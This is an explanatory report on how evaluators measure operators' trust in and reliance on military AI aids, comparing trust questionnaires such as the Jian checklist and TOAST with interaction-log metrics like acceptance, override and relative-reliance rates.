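# Interaction logs and trust questionnaires as measures of operator reliance on military AI

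## What is the difference between trusting a system and relying on it?

Armed forces use AI aids that sort sensor data, label possible targets and recommend actions to a human operator. Evaluators have two main sources of evidence about how far operators rely on such an aid. In a trust questionnaire, operators report what they think of the system. An interaction log is a time-stamped record of what the system displayed and what the operator did. Questionnaires measure trust and logs measure reliance, and their results often conflict.

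An imaginary operator reviews an aid's target classifications during an exercise and can accept or change each label. In the questionnaire afterwards, she writes that she distrusts the aid because it once labelled a fuel lorry as a missile launcher. The log shows that she accepted 96 of its 100 labels. Both records can be accurate. She may have accepted labels she doubted because she had four seconds for each and nothing else to consult. Or she may have checked every label against the imagery and found those 96 correct, in which case the aid hardly influenced her.

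### Attitude and behaviour

Most researchers in this field start from the definition of trust given by Lee and See (2004). Their paper, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to failure. Reliance is behaviour in which the system's output, or lack of output, shapes what the operator does. Some authors, including Patton in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), call this behaviour "dependence".

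Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They explain this with a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The operator in the example believes that the aid confuses lorries with launchers, so she distrusts it and intends to check every label. But the labels arrive faster than she can check them, and she accepts them. An operator may also trust an automatic mode and intend to use it, but leave it off because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

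In extreme cases, people rely on a system they trust little or not at all. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) treats this as evidence that trust and reliance are separate constructs (concepts that researchers define to explain what they observe). The distinction affects measurement, because trust is a latent variable, which researchers have to infer because they cannot observe it directly. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) match self-report and physiological measures to the attitude of trust, and behavioural measures to the later step at which a person takes a risk on the machine.

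### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a state of the operator, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system, roughly how well it serves the operator's goals. In *Developing AI Trust*, a paper for US defence testers, Razin and Alexander (2024) stress that trustworthiness also varies with the task, the environment and the level of risk.

Their main example is the Patriot air defence system. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, testing against aircraft consisted of a few intercept flights, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories. During the invasion, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features absent from the tests. Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three aircrew. Regardless of what its crews thought of it, the system was trustworthy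 against missiles but much less so when many friendly aircraft were flying.

Trust varies too, and for different reasons. Hoff and Bashir, in *Trust in Automation* (2015), reviewed 127 studies and divided trust into three layers:

- Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general. Culture and age affect it.
- Situational trust depends on the circumstances of the moment, such as the task, the risks, and the operator's mood and self-confidence.
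- Learned trust comes from experience with a particular system, including the failures that the operator has seen.

An operator who has never used an aid can report little beyond her disposition to trust and the aid's reputation. Kohn and colleagues note that disposition has less influence as operators gain experience, so the same questionnaire item can measure different layers of trust in the first week and in the sixth month.

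### Responding to alerts and responding to silence

Many aids raise an alert only when they detect something. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) separated two responses to such a system. Alert compliance means acting on an alert or recommendation. Non-alert reliance means taking no action because the system has raised no alert. Meyer calls these "compliance" and "reliance", which can confuse readers who use "reliance" for both, as this report does.

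An invented example shows why an operator can sensibly depend heavily on an aid's silence but act on few of its alerts. Suppose an aid monitors 1,000 radar tracks, of which 20 are hostile. It alerts on 95% of the hostile tracks and, wrongly, on 5% of the harmless ones. It therefore gives 19 correct alerts and 49 false alarms, misses 1 hostile track, and correctly stays silent on 931 harmless ones.

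- Chance that an alert is right (the positive predictive value): 19 / (19 + 49) = 28%
- Chance that silence is right (the negative predictive value): 931 / (931 + 1) = 99.9%

An operator who knew these figures would doubt the aid's alerts but feel confident when it gave none. She would find it hard to answer "Do you trust the aid?" with one number.

False alarms give operators reason to doubt later alerts, so operators are usually expected to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. After a miss, operators have reason to doubt that no alert means there is nothing to detect, so they are also expected to go back to watching the raw data and neglect their other work.

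Experiments only partly support this. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran an Army-funded laboratory study with 32 students. Each student tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for system failures. One group had no aid and another had a perfect aid. The third group's aid caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials. The fourth group had an aid that missed 32 of 40 failures and never gave a false alarm.

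As expected, students with the miss-prone aid responded to its rare alerts about as fast as students with the perfect aid (0.37 versus 0.41 seconds), but they tracked worse because they kept looking at the gauge. Students whose aid gave false alarms took longer to respond to correct alerts (1.69 seconds), and they also tracked poorly while the aid was silent, even though its silence was always right. As one of several possible explanations, Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is obvious at once, whereas a miss may go unnoticed, so false alarms may lower a person's opinion of the whole aid. The groups had only about eight students each, so the direction of the effects deserves more weight than their size.

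### Misuse, disuse, complacency and calibration

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation. False alarms commonly cause disuse, and they often occur because designers set the alert threshold without considering how rare the target is, as in the radar example.

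Complacency is a form of misuse in which an operator checks a system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Seldom checking a nearly perfect aid on a trivial task is therefore not complacency, though checking a poor aid every ten minutes may be. Razin and Alexander apply the term to the Patriot shootdowns. The crews had the time and the means to examine the tracks and stop the engagements, but did not. Razin and Alexander attribute this to training that had taught the crews to trust the system instead of questioning it. That explanation is plausible, but the crews' behaviour does not establish that they trusted the system, because crews who privately doubted it but followed their training would have done the same.

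A complacency questionnaire can also be misleading about how well people monitor automation. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%.

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust or reliance and how well the system performs. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. They also define resolution as how finely trust separates different levels of capability. Resolution is poor when a large change in the system's performance barely changes the operator's trust. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function of the system or a particular moment. If an aid labels vehicles correctly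 95% of the time by day and 60% of the time at night, an operator who trusts it at a steady, middling level trusts it too little by day and too much at night, though her average trust may match its average performance.

An operator can also rely on an aid at the right overall rate but in the wrong cases. If an aid gets 90 labels in 100 right and an operator accepts 90, her acceptance rate matches the aid's accuracy. Yet she could have accepted all 10 wrong labels and rejected 10 right ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore treat appropriate reliance as following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice in each case.

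### When researchers use reliance to measure trust

Many studies nevertheless use reliance as their measure of trust, partly because repeated questions interrupt work. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) calls self-report too intrusive for applied settings and counts accepting advice among the behavioural measures of trust. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) describes reliance as a "behavioral proxy measure for trust", but says the relation between the two is imperfect. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms and misses have different effects on "operator trust", but they measured response times, detection and tracking error, and report no measure of the students' attitudes.

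As *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out, two people may rely on the same system even though one thinks it highly trustworthy and the other thinks poorly of it, and their behaviour alone will not tell them apart. A researcher who infers trust from the log would give the operator with the 96 accepted labels a high trust score, although she reported low trust.

Lee and See also warn that treating trust as a behaviour confuses its effects with those of workload, situation awareness and self-confidence. If a test team doubles the number of tracks per hour and acceptance rises, a measure that uses acceptance as a proxy for trust will show trust rising, when the operators may simply have run out of time. If the team concludes that operators trust the system too much, it will retrain them to be more sceptical, which does little for people who are already sceptical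 and need more time or a second source of data.

Using reliance as a proxy for trust also hides the strain of depending on a system one distrusts. Patton describes an operator under heavy workload who distrusts a system but has to depend on it. This conflict can add stress and lead the operator to monitor the system more, which leaves less attention for other tasks. A colleague who trusts the same system may accept just as many recommendations and have more attention left for other work.

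A trust questionnaire is also no substitute for a measure of reliance, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on explainable AI, argues that behavioural measures are poorly suited to capturing attitudes and that attitude scales may be inadequate for capturing behaviour. An evaluator who wants to know whether operators check the aid's output has to observe what they do.

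### Correlation, measurement reliability and construct validity

A correlation, written *r*, expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (they rise together exactly). Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Patton's average correlation between trust and reliance across earlier experiments was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. Most correlations of this kind compare different people, so they do not show whether one person relies more on a system as their trust in it grows.

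Measurement reliability is the consistency of a measure, which is separate from the reliability of the automation. Internal consistency is how closely the items of a questionnaire agree with each other. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. Lee and See report that Julian Rotter's scale of trust in other people had an internal consistency of 0.76 and a test-retest reliability of 0.56 over seven months. Low test-retest reliability can mean that the measure is noisy or that the people changed, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which.

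Measurement noise also weakens correlations. In the standard formula, the expected observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a trust scale and a reliance measure each have a reliability of 0.70, a true correlation of 0.50 will appear as about 0.35. A weak observed link between trust and reliance may therefore be partly due to unreliable measurement.

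Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) calls it the main criterion for any measurement, and Kohn and colleagues warn that it is hard to establish for something as hidden as trust. A consistent measure is not necessarily valid. Two analysts who compute an acceptance rate from the same log will get the same number, but that number can still be a poor measure of trust.

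## What do trust questionnaires measure?

In a trust questionnaire, operators rate several statements about a system, and evaluators combine the ratings into a score. The statements may concern the system's qualities, the operator's feelings about it, or the operator's attitude to machines in general. Researchers have proposed more than 60 such questionnaires for automation, robots and computers, according to Razin and Alexander. The most widely used is a 12-item checklist that researchers in Buffalo, New York, developed for the US Air Force in the 1990s.

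### How the 12-item checklist came about

Earlier questionnaires rested on their authors' theories of trust. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, wanted to base theirs on data, so they ran three studies of words:

1. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether each of 138 words was related to trust, and described trust and distrust in their own words. The researchers dropped most of the unrelated or ambiguous words, added new ones from the descriptions, and kept 96.
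2. A group of 120 students rated how closely each of the 96 words was related to trust or to distrust.
3. Another 30 students took 30 of those words and rated the similarity of every possible pair (435 in all), such as "love" and "sneaky".

Jian and colleagues then grouped the words that people had judged similar and wrote one statement for each of the 12 groups. "Deception", "lie", "betray" and four similar words became "The system is deceptive". "Fidelity" and "loyalty" became "The system is dependable". Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five statements express distrust: the system is deceptive or underhanded, its actions will do harm, and the respondent is suspicious or wary of it. The other seven cover confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity.

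None of these students rated a system they had used. An expert review in George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales says that Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned words into statements, and that it is unclear whether they tested the statements. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and asked for a validation experiment in which researchers make a system worse and check whether ratings and use both fall.

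The statements also differ in what they measure. "I can trust the system" expresses an attitude, while "The system is reliable" expresses a belief about the system, which Kohn and colleagues would class as perceived trustworthiness. "I am familiar with the system" expresses neither, because a person can know a system well and distrust it for that reason.

### One score or two?

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. They based this on the second word study, where words that some people rated as close to trust were words that others rated as far from distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95. An evaluator can therefore get a single score by subtracting each distrust rating from 8, so that a 7 for "deceptive" becomes a 1, and then averaging all 12 numbers.

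Jian and colleagues calculated that correlation across words, using the average rating of each, so it shows that "trust" and "distrust" are near-opposites in English, but not that someone who is confident in a particular system has no suspicions about it.

A single score can hide a mixture of trust and distrust. An operator who marks 4 for all 12 statements scores 4.0. Another operator finds the aid fairly dependable but is quite wary of it. She marks 5 for every trust statement and 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6 for the distrust statements, and she also scores 4.0.

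Factor analysis finds groups of questionnaire items whose ratings rise and fall together. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 503 completed checklists from 91 people. The data came from six US Army studies in which participants worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulated environment. The five distrust items formed one group and the seven trust items another, with the familiarity item fitting worst. With the distrust items reversed, the correlation between the two groups was 0.56, or 0.69 when the researchers used only each person's first checklist.

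The scoring method changed the result of one of these studies, in which 20 people classified possible threats with a target-recognition aid. In one version, the aid inferred missing parts of its reasoning from the participant's input, and in the other, participants had to fill them in themselves. On the single score, trust was significantly lower in the second version. When Wright and colleagues scored the trust and distrust items separately, the drop in trust (from 5.16 to 4.50) just missed significance, and distrust did not change significantly.

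Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, found the same split between trust and distrust in a larger experiment. They showed 1,485 US residents videos of a chatbot and an automated car, one behaving well and the other badly. A one-dimensional model fitted the ratings poorly. A model with separate trust and distrust factors fitted better, though one of the three main measures of fit still missed its target.

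The ratings could split this way even if trust and distrust are not separate attitudes, because the distrust statements are all worded unfavourably and all come first. Scharowski and colleagues have some evidence against wording or position as the explanation, because the two scores related differently to other measures. People who reported more positive emotions tended to report moderately more trust, but only slightly less distrust. Evaluators can safely report both averages whatever the explanation, because readers can combine them but cannot recover them from a published total.

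### Skewed, careless and altered questionnaires

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that the original version of the checklist skews answers towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that used it unaltered, so the skew may have affected many published results. The order of the items could contribute, since the original form lists five unfavourable statements about the system before any favourable one. A test team can check this by giving half of its operators the favourable statements first.

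A constant upward skew matters little when evaluators compare two aids, because it raises both scores by the same amount. It matters more if a programme sets a pass mark, such as an average of 5 out of 7, because a mediocre aid could then pass.

Some people tend to agree with almost any statement. If an operator marks 7 throughout the checklist, reversing the distrust items gives her an unremarkable overall score of 4.5. Scoring trust and distrust separately gives her the maximum for both, which an analyst should notice. Wright and colleagues removed forms with the same answer to every item, forms with contradictory answers, and forms completed in less than six seconds. Together with incomplete forms and forms from people standing in for missing participants, these made up 101 of the 604 collected.

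Researchers also change the wording to suit their own systems. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI do this, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". The *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it. Scharowski and colleagues made a similar change, from "system" to "AI", but they tested the altered scale, which researchers rarely do. In a military trial, a new label alone could change the scores if the first form refers to "the targeting aid" and the second to "the AI".

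### What Cronbach's alpha shows

Researchers usually support a questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency (how closely the items agree). For a scale of *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between pairs, the standardised form is:

α = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, recommend an alpha above 0.7 for an experimental scale and above 0.8 for an established one. They also warn that alpha rises with the number of items. If the average correlation between items is 0.30, alpha is 0.56 for 3 items, 0.84 for 12 and 0.94 for 40, although the items are no better in the longer scales.

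A high alpha does not show that a scale measures only one thing. Suppose 12 items form two sets of six, with correlations of 0.60 within each set and zero between the sets. The average correlation over all 66 pairs is 0.27, which gives an alpha of 0.82 even though the scale covers two unrelated concepts. Similarly, *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.94 for the checklist's 12 items but finds two factors in the same data.

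An alpha can also be too high. Razin and Feigh advise keeping it below 0.95, or even below 0.90, because a higher value may be a sign that the items repeat each other. In Wright and colleagues' data, the ratings for "dependable" and "reliable" correlated at 0.90, so asking about both added little.

Researchers also cannot use alpha to detect an error that all operators share. If every operator adds a point to each favourable rating, the items will agree with each other as well as they did before. Evidence of validity has to come from other tests, such as checking whether scores fall when a system gets worse.

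McGrath and colleagues tested the checklist in two studies with 540 people in total. Each person read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a shopping assistant. In one study the application had performed well or badly, and in the other it had acted with high or low integrity. Checklist scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better versions. Scores also predicted whether people said they would use the application, which is weaker evidence than a link with observed reliance.

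The participants only read about these applications and had nothing to lose if one failed. Lee and See defined trust as requiring vulnerability. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a survey of experimental methods, found that studies often don't fully include vulnerability and other elements of trust in their experiments. A scale that separates good systems from bad ones when people only read about them may work less well when operators have something at stake.

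### How other scales compare

Razin and Feigh found that validation varied greatly across questionnaires. Researchers in different fields used different names for the same concepts and kept to familiar scales, while many newcomers wrote their own. The results nevertheless pointed to a common model. Razin and Alexander describe three parts on which the field increasingly agrees: whether the system is capable, whether it follows the norms and laws that matter to the user, and whether it supports the user's goals.

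The scales below differ mainly in length and in what people rate.

| Scale | Length | What people rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jian checklist | 12 items | Trust and distrust of a system |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI | 40 items, or 14 in the short form | How often a robot will behave in certain ways |
| TOAST | 9 items | Their understanding of the system, and its performance |
| Short Trust in Automation Scale | 3 items | Confidence, reliability and trust |
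| Merritt and Ilgen's propensity scale | 6 items | Their general tendency to trust machines |
| Trust probe | 1 item | Trust at that moment |

In Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI (2016), a questionnaire for human-robot interaction, respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet certain criteria. Where a criterion is measurable, evaluators can compare the estimate with the system's record. For example, an operator who expects an aid to be right 95% of the time is overconfident if it is right 70% of the time. Razin and Alexander include the scale among their recommendations for testers. Kohn and colleagues consider the 14-item version more suitable for automation, because some of the items it leaves out fit a physical robot better than software.

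The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) explains that researchers previously had to infer trust from watching people rely on a system, and needed a validated way to measure it. Heather Wojton and colleagues published the scale in 2020, with four items on understanding and five on performance. They tested it on separate military-affiliated and civilian samples, found the same two factors in both, and showed that scores predicted related measures. Few of the other scales have comparable evidence from military respondents.

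TOAST also has no items about the system's intentions, whereas operators completing the Jian checklist must judge whether, say, a vehicle classifier is "underhanded". But TOAST measures understanding and performance, which Kohn and colleagues call proximate causes of trust. An operator may understand an aid and think it performs well, yet be unwilling to depend on it when a mistake could kill someone.

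Propensity scales measure dispositional trust, so their items do not concern the system under test. Merritt and Ilgen's six items measure the tendency to trust machines. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a related 10-item scale for the tendency to become complacent and reports testing it on 475 people online.

In McGrath and colleagues' study of performance, people with a stronger tendency to trust machines gave higher checklist scores to applications that had worked well (correlations of 0.41 to 0.67), but this tendency was almost unrelated to scores for applications that had worked badly (−0.09 to 0.15). Disposition may matter less once a system has given people clear reasons for doubt, though the difference was less clear in the study of integrity. A propensity scale is mainly useful to evaluators for checking before a trial whether one group of operators already trusts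 machines more than another.

### When to ask, and how often

A questionnaire at the end of an exercise gives one score for a period that may have included both successes and failures. Researchers can follow changes in trust by using trust probes, which are ratings collected repeatedly during the task. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, they chose an image, received an automated recommendation, made a final choice, and then marked their trust on a line. The researchers could therefore relate each change in trust to the trial that had just ended. They found that people judged the aid partly by the trial's outcome.

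Kohn and colleagues describe an even quicker method in which people report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. This barely interrupts the task, but it does not measure the size of each change, so three "down" responses could mean mild irritation or a complete loss of trust.

Researchers cannot calculate internal consistency for single-question measures of trust, and these measures cannot separate trust from distrust. Scharowski and colleagues also object that most of them have never been properly validated.

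As a compromise, McGrath and colleagues made a short scale from three items in the Jian checklist, those on confidence, reliability and trust. In a test with good and bad versions of an assistant, average scores differed by 2.1 standard deviations on the short scale and 1.6 on the full one. However, the short scale's alpha was 0.97, above Razin and Feigh's ceiling, so its items are nearly redundant. None of them covers distrust or integrity.

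Razin and Alexander recommend short surveys during a task, and longer ones before and after it or between missions. They warn about survey fatigue, in which people tire of questions and answer them less carefully. Wright and colleagues' Army data are consistent with this. About a third of the expected forms were missing in the two studies that scheduled the checklist up to 17 or 22 times per person, compared with 4% in the four studies that scheduled it no more than four times. The studies also differed in other ways, so fatigue is only one possible reason for the gap.

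Asking operators about their trust can also change what the evaluator wants to measure. McGrath and colleagues point out that questionnaires interrupt people's work with an AI system and may influence it. An operator who has just rated her trust in an aid may check its next label more carefully. Waiting for a quiet moment to ask reduces the interruption, but the ratings then leave out the busiest periods, when she may have had the least time to check.

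### Pressure to answer favourably in a military unit

Operators may have reasons to report more trust than they feel. Mezzacappa and colleagues (2025) note that the US defence department's strategy for responsible AI makes "warfighter trust" one of its tenets. Razin and Alexander add that vendors have an interest in maximising trust, and that leaders often feel pressure for particular programmes to succeed. If a commander has publicly backed an aid, a junior operator may worry that a low rating will look like disloyalty or a lack of skill. Operators can also feel pressure to report less trust than they have when experienced crew members openly dislike the new system.

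Evaluators can reduce this pressure by having someone outside the chain of command collect the forms and giving commanders only group averages. In a crew of three, even an average may reveal that one member was critical, and who it was. Evaluators couldn't match fully anonymous answers to a person's interaction log, so they can use code numbers and have an independent party keep the list linking codes to names. To estimate the effect of the pressure, they could randomly assign operators to named or coded forms and compare the scores.

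### Why an operator distrusts a system

Surveys capture only what people are consciously aware of, as Razin and Alexander point out, but they can provide reasons that no log contains. The log for the imaginary operator who accepted 96 of 100 labels includes the label that identified a fuel lorry as a missile launcher, but it does not show that this mistake is why she distrusts the aid. An open question, such as "Describe a moment when you doubted the aid", could reveal that. It could also reveal causes that never appeared on her screen, such as a story from another unit or uncertainty about who would be responsible for a wrongful strike.

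Ratings on separate topics can also help evaluators choose a remedy. If operators rate an aid's performance highly but say they do not understand it, they may need training. If they understand it well but rate its performance poorly, training is unlikely to help, and the developers should look at the errors that operators report.

John Lee and Neville Moray's paired questions from 1994 help explain why operators override an aid. Operators rate their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing the task themselves. Suppose two operators override the same 10 labels. One thinks the aid is poor, while the other thinks it is good but is sure that she can identify those vehicles better. Their logs are identical, and only their ratings show that they had different reasons.

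## What do acceptance and override rates show?

Most logs contain each recommendation and the operator's final decision. Evaluators can compute two rates from them:

- Acceptance rate = recommendations the operator adopts / all recommendations
- Override rate = recommendations the operator rejects or reverses / all recommendations

Acceptance and override rates add up to 100% only if operators have to answer every recommendation. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, and an operator accepts 70, rejects 10 and lets 20 expire. She has accepted 70% of all recommendations but 88% of those she answered. On some interfaces a recommendation takes effect unless the operator intervenes, so the log may record an acceptance when she never looked at the recommendation. Evaluators who compare two units, or two versions of an aid, need to count expired, edited and automatically accepted recommendations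 the same way for both.

If an aid produces output only when it detects something, its acceptance rate measures how often operators comply with alerts, but not how much they rely on the absence of an alert. In the earlier radar example, the rate would cover the 68 alerts and omit the 932 tracks for which the aid gave no alert.

### Why agreement is not reliance

An operator who would have reached the same answer alone has not relied on the aid, even though the log records an acceptance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, criticise studies that only count how often people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Such a count cannot separate people who recognised good advice from people who already held the same view. The operator's initial answer also matters when assigning responsibility for errors, because an aid that leads an operator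 to abandon a correct answer has done harm, whereas one that repeats her own mistake has only failed to help.

To separate these cases, researchers ask for a first judgment, show the AI's advice, and then ask for a final decision. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. When the first judgment and the advice differ on a yes/no question, one of them must be right, which leaves four possible outcomes:

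| First disagreement | Operator switches | Operator keeps her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator wrong, AI right | Correct reliance on the AI | Underreliance |
| Operator right, AI wrong | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

Three measures can be calculated from the table. The switch fraction needs only the first judgment, the advice and the final decision. The other two, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced, also need the ground truth (the correct answer).

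- Switch fraction = cases in which the operator switches to the AI's answer / cases in which they first disagree
- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the operator is first wrong, the AI is right and the operator switches / all cases in which the operator is first wrong and the AI is right
- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the operator is first right, the AI is wrong and the operator keeps her answer / all cases in which the operator is first right and the AI is wrong

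Both relative measures run from 0 to 1, and an operator with perfect judgment would score 1 on each. They exclude every case in which the operator and the AI initially agree because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes, nobody can infer reliance from those cases. The measures therefore leave out shared mistakes, however serious, such as when the operator and the AI both take a decoy for a real launcher.

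Published figures for "overreliance" are hard to compare because studies define the term differently. About half the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review count any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, even when the person was already wrong before seeing it. About as many use relative measures, which exclude those cases.

### Three operators who accept 90 recommendations

Suppose an aid makes 100 yes/no calls, such as whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, and gets 90 right. Three operators each record a first judgment, see the aid's call and make a final decision.

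Operators A and B initially make the same judgments. They agree with the aid on 80 calls, all of them correct, and disagree on 20. The aid is right on 10 of those 20 and wrong on the other 10. Operator A then switches to the aid's answer only where the aid is right, and Operator B only where it is wrong. Operator C initially agrees with the aid on 90 calls and never switches.

| Measure | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
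|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Switch fraction | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% | 0/10 = 0% |
| Relative AI reliance | 10/10 = 1 | 0/10 = 0 | 0, or no cases |
| Relative self-reliance | 10/10 = 1 | 0/10 = 0 | 1, or no cases |
| Final accuracy | 100% | 80% | 80% to 100% |

A, B and the aid would each have scored 90% alone. With the aid, A scores 100% and B scores 80%, so B would have done better by ignoring the aid or by following it every time. The aid never influenced C, whose accuracy depends on which 10 of its calls she disputed. She scores 100% if they were the aid's 10 mistakes and 80% if the aid was right on all of them.

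All three have the same acceptance rate. C has a different switch fraction from A and B, who have the same switch fraction as each other but differ on the relative measures and in final accuracy.

Even with the full record, two analysts could report different overreliance rates for B, who gave up a correct answer in 10 cases. One could divide those 10 cases by her 20 disagreements, using a formula that Raees and Papangelis list, and report 50%, while the other could divide them by the 10 disagreements in which she was right and report 100%.

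### When is an acceptance rate too high?

No acceptance rate is correct for every aid. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, list three tests that researchers use to call acceptance excessive, and they give different verdicts on operator B:

- Acceptance exceeds the aid's accuracy. B passes, because both figures are 90%.
- Acceptance is higher for wrong recommendations than for right ones. B fails, because she accepts all 10 wrong recommendations but only 80 of the 90 right ones (89%).
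- The operator accepts wrong advice when she was right more often than she accepts right advice when she was wrong. B fails again, by 100% to 0%.

Only the test that compares acceptance with accuracy can work without first judgments or case-by-case ground truth, and it misses B's problem completely.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculated how much accuracy can vary at a given acceptance rate in yes/no tasks. If an aid is right 90% of the time and an operator accepts 90% of its recommendations, final accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 100%, depending on which 10% she overrides. An operator who cannot tell good recommendations from bad is in effect overriding at random. Over 100 decisions, she can expect to keep about 81 correct recommendations and fix about one mistake, for an accuracy of 82%.

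The analysis also gives evaluators a warning sign that requires only the override rate and the aid's overall accuracy. If the override rate is more than twice the aid's error rate, the final decisions must be less accurate than the aid's own. For example, an operator who overrides 25 of 100 recommendations from the 90% aid can correct at most 10 mistakes. At least 15 of her overrides replace right answers with wrong ones, so her accuracy cannot exceed 85%. The rule also holds when there are more than two possible labels, but accuracy may then be even lower because an operator who rejects a wrong label may not choose the right one.

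Accuracy alone is also a poor guide to reliance. In an example adapted from Schoeffer and colleagues, an aid is right 70% of the time, and operators who accept half its recommendations at random are right 50% of the time. Either of two training courses raises the operators' accuracy to 60%. The first cuts acceptance to 30%, and operators then accept only correct recommendations but reject many other correct ones. The second raises acceptance to 90%, and every remaining override is a mistake. A commander who saw only the accuracy figures would think the courses equally good.

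Schoeffer and colleagues propose a measure of reliance quality for logs that contain ground truth but no first judgments. It places an operator's accuracy on a scale from 0, the lowest accuracy possible at her acceptance rate, to 1, the highest. Operator A scores 1 and operator B scores 0. Random overrides would score 0.1 in this example, so evaluators should not treat 0.5 as the chance level. The measure also cannot show whether the aid influenced an operator, because C could score the same as A.

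### Experiments that recorded first judgments

A rising acceptance rate can be misleading, as a laboratory study of drone security shows. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with some knowledge of AI to review 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The detection system was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six. One group saw only the system's verdict, another could explore explanations on a dashboard, and a third could question a chatbot that drew on the same explanations.

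| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switch fraction | 31% | 57% | 57% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

The chatbot did best on agreement, but people who used it kept a correct first answer against wrong advice only 11% of the time, compared with 57% for people who saw the verdict alone. Chatbot users were 71% accurate, barely above the 70% they would have achieved by accepting every verdict. The self-reliance figures (11% and 57%) are based on very few cases per person, because the system was wrong only six times and people's first answers were not always right in those cases. The differences across the three groups were statistically significant, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report a separate test comparing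 self-reliance between the chatbot and dashboard groups.

Other experiments show that the two relative measures need not move together. In Schemmer and colleagues' own study, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Highlighting the words behind the AI's advice raised relative AI reliance from 0.30 to 0.39, while relative self-reliance barely changed (0.72 and 0.69). People took good advice more often, but were not clearly more likely to take bad advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), by contrast, explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

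An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people don't override wrong advice more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

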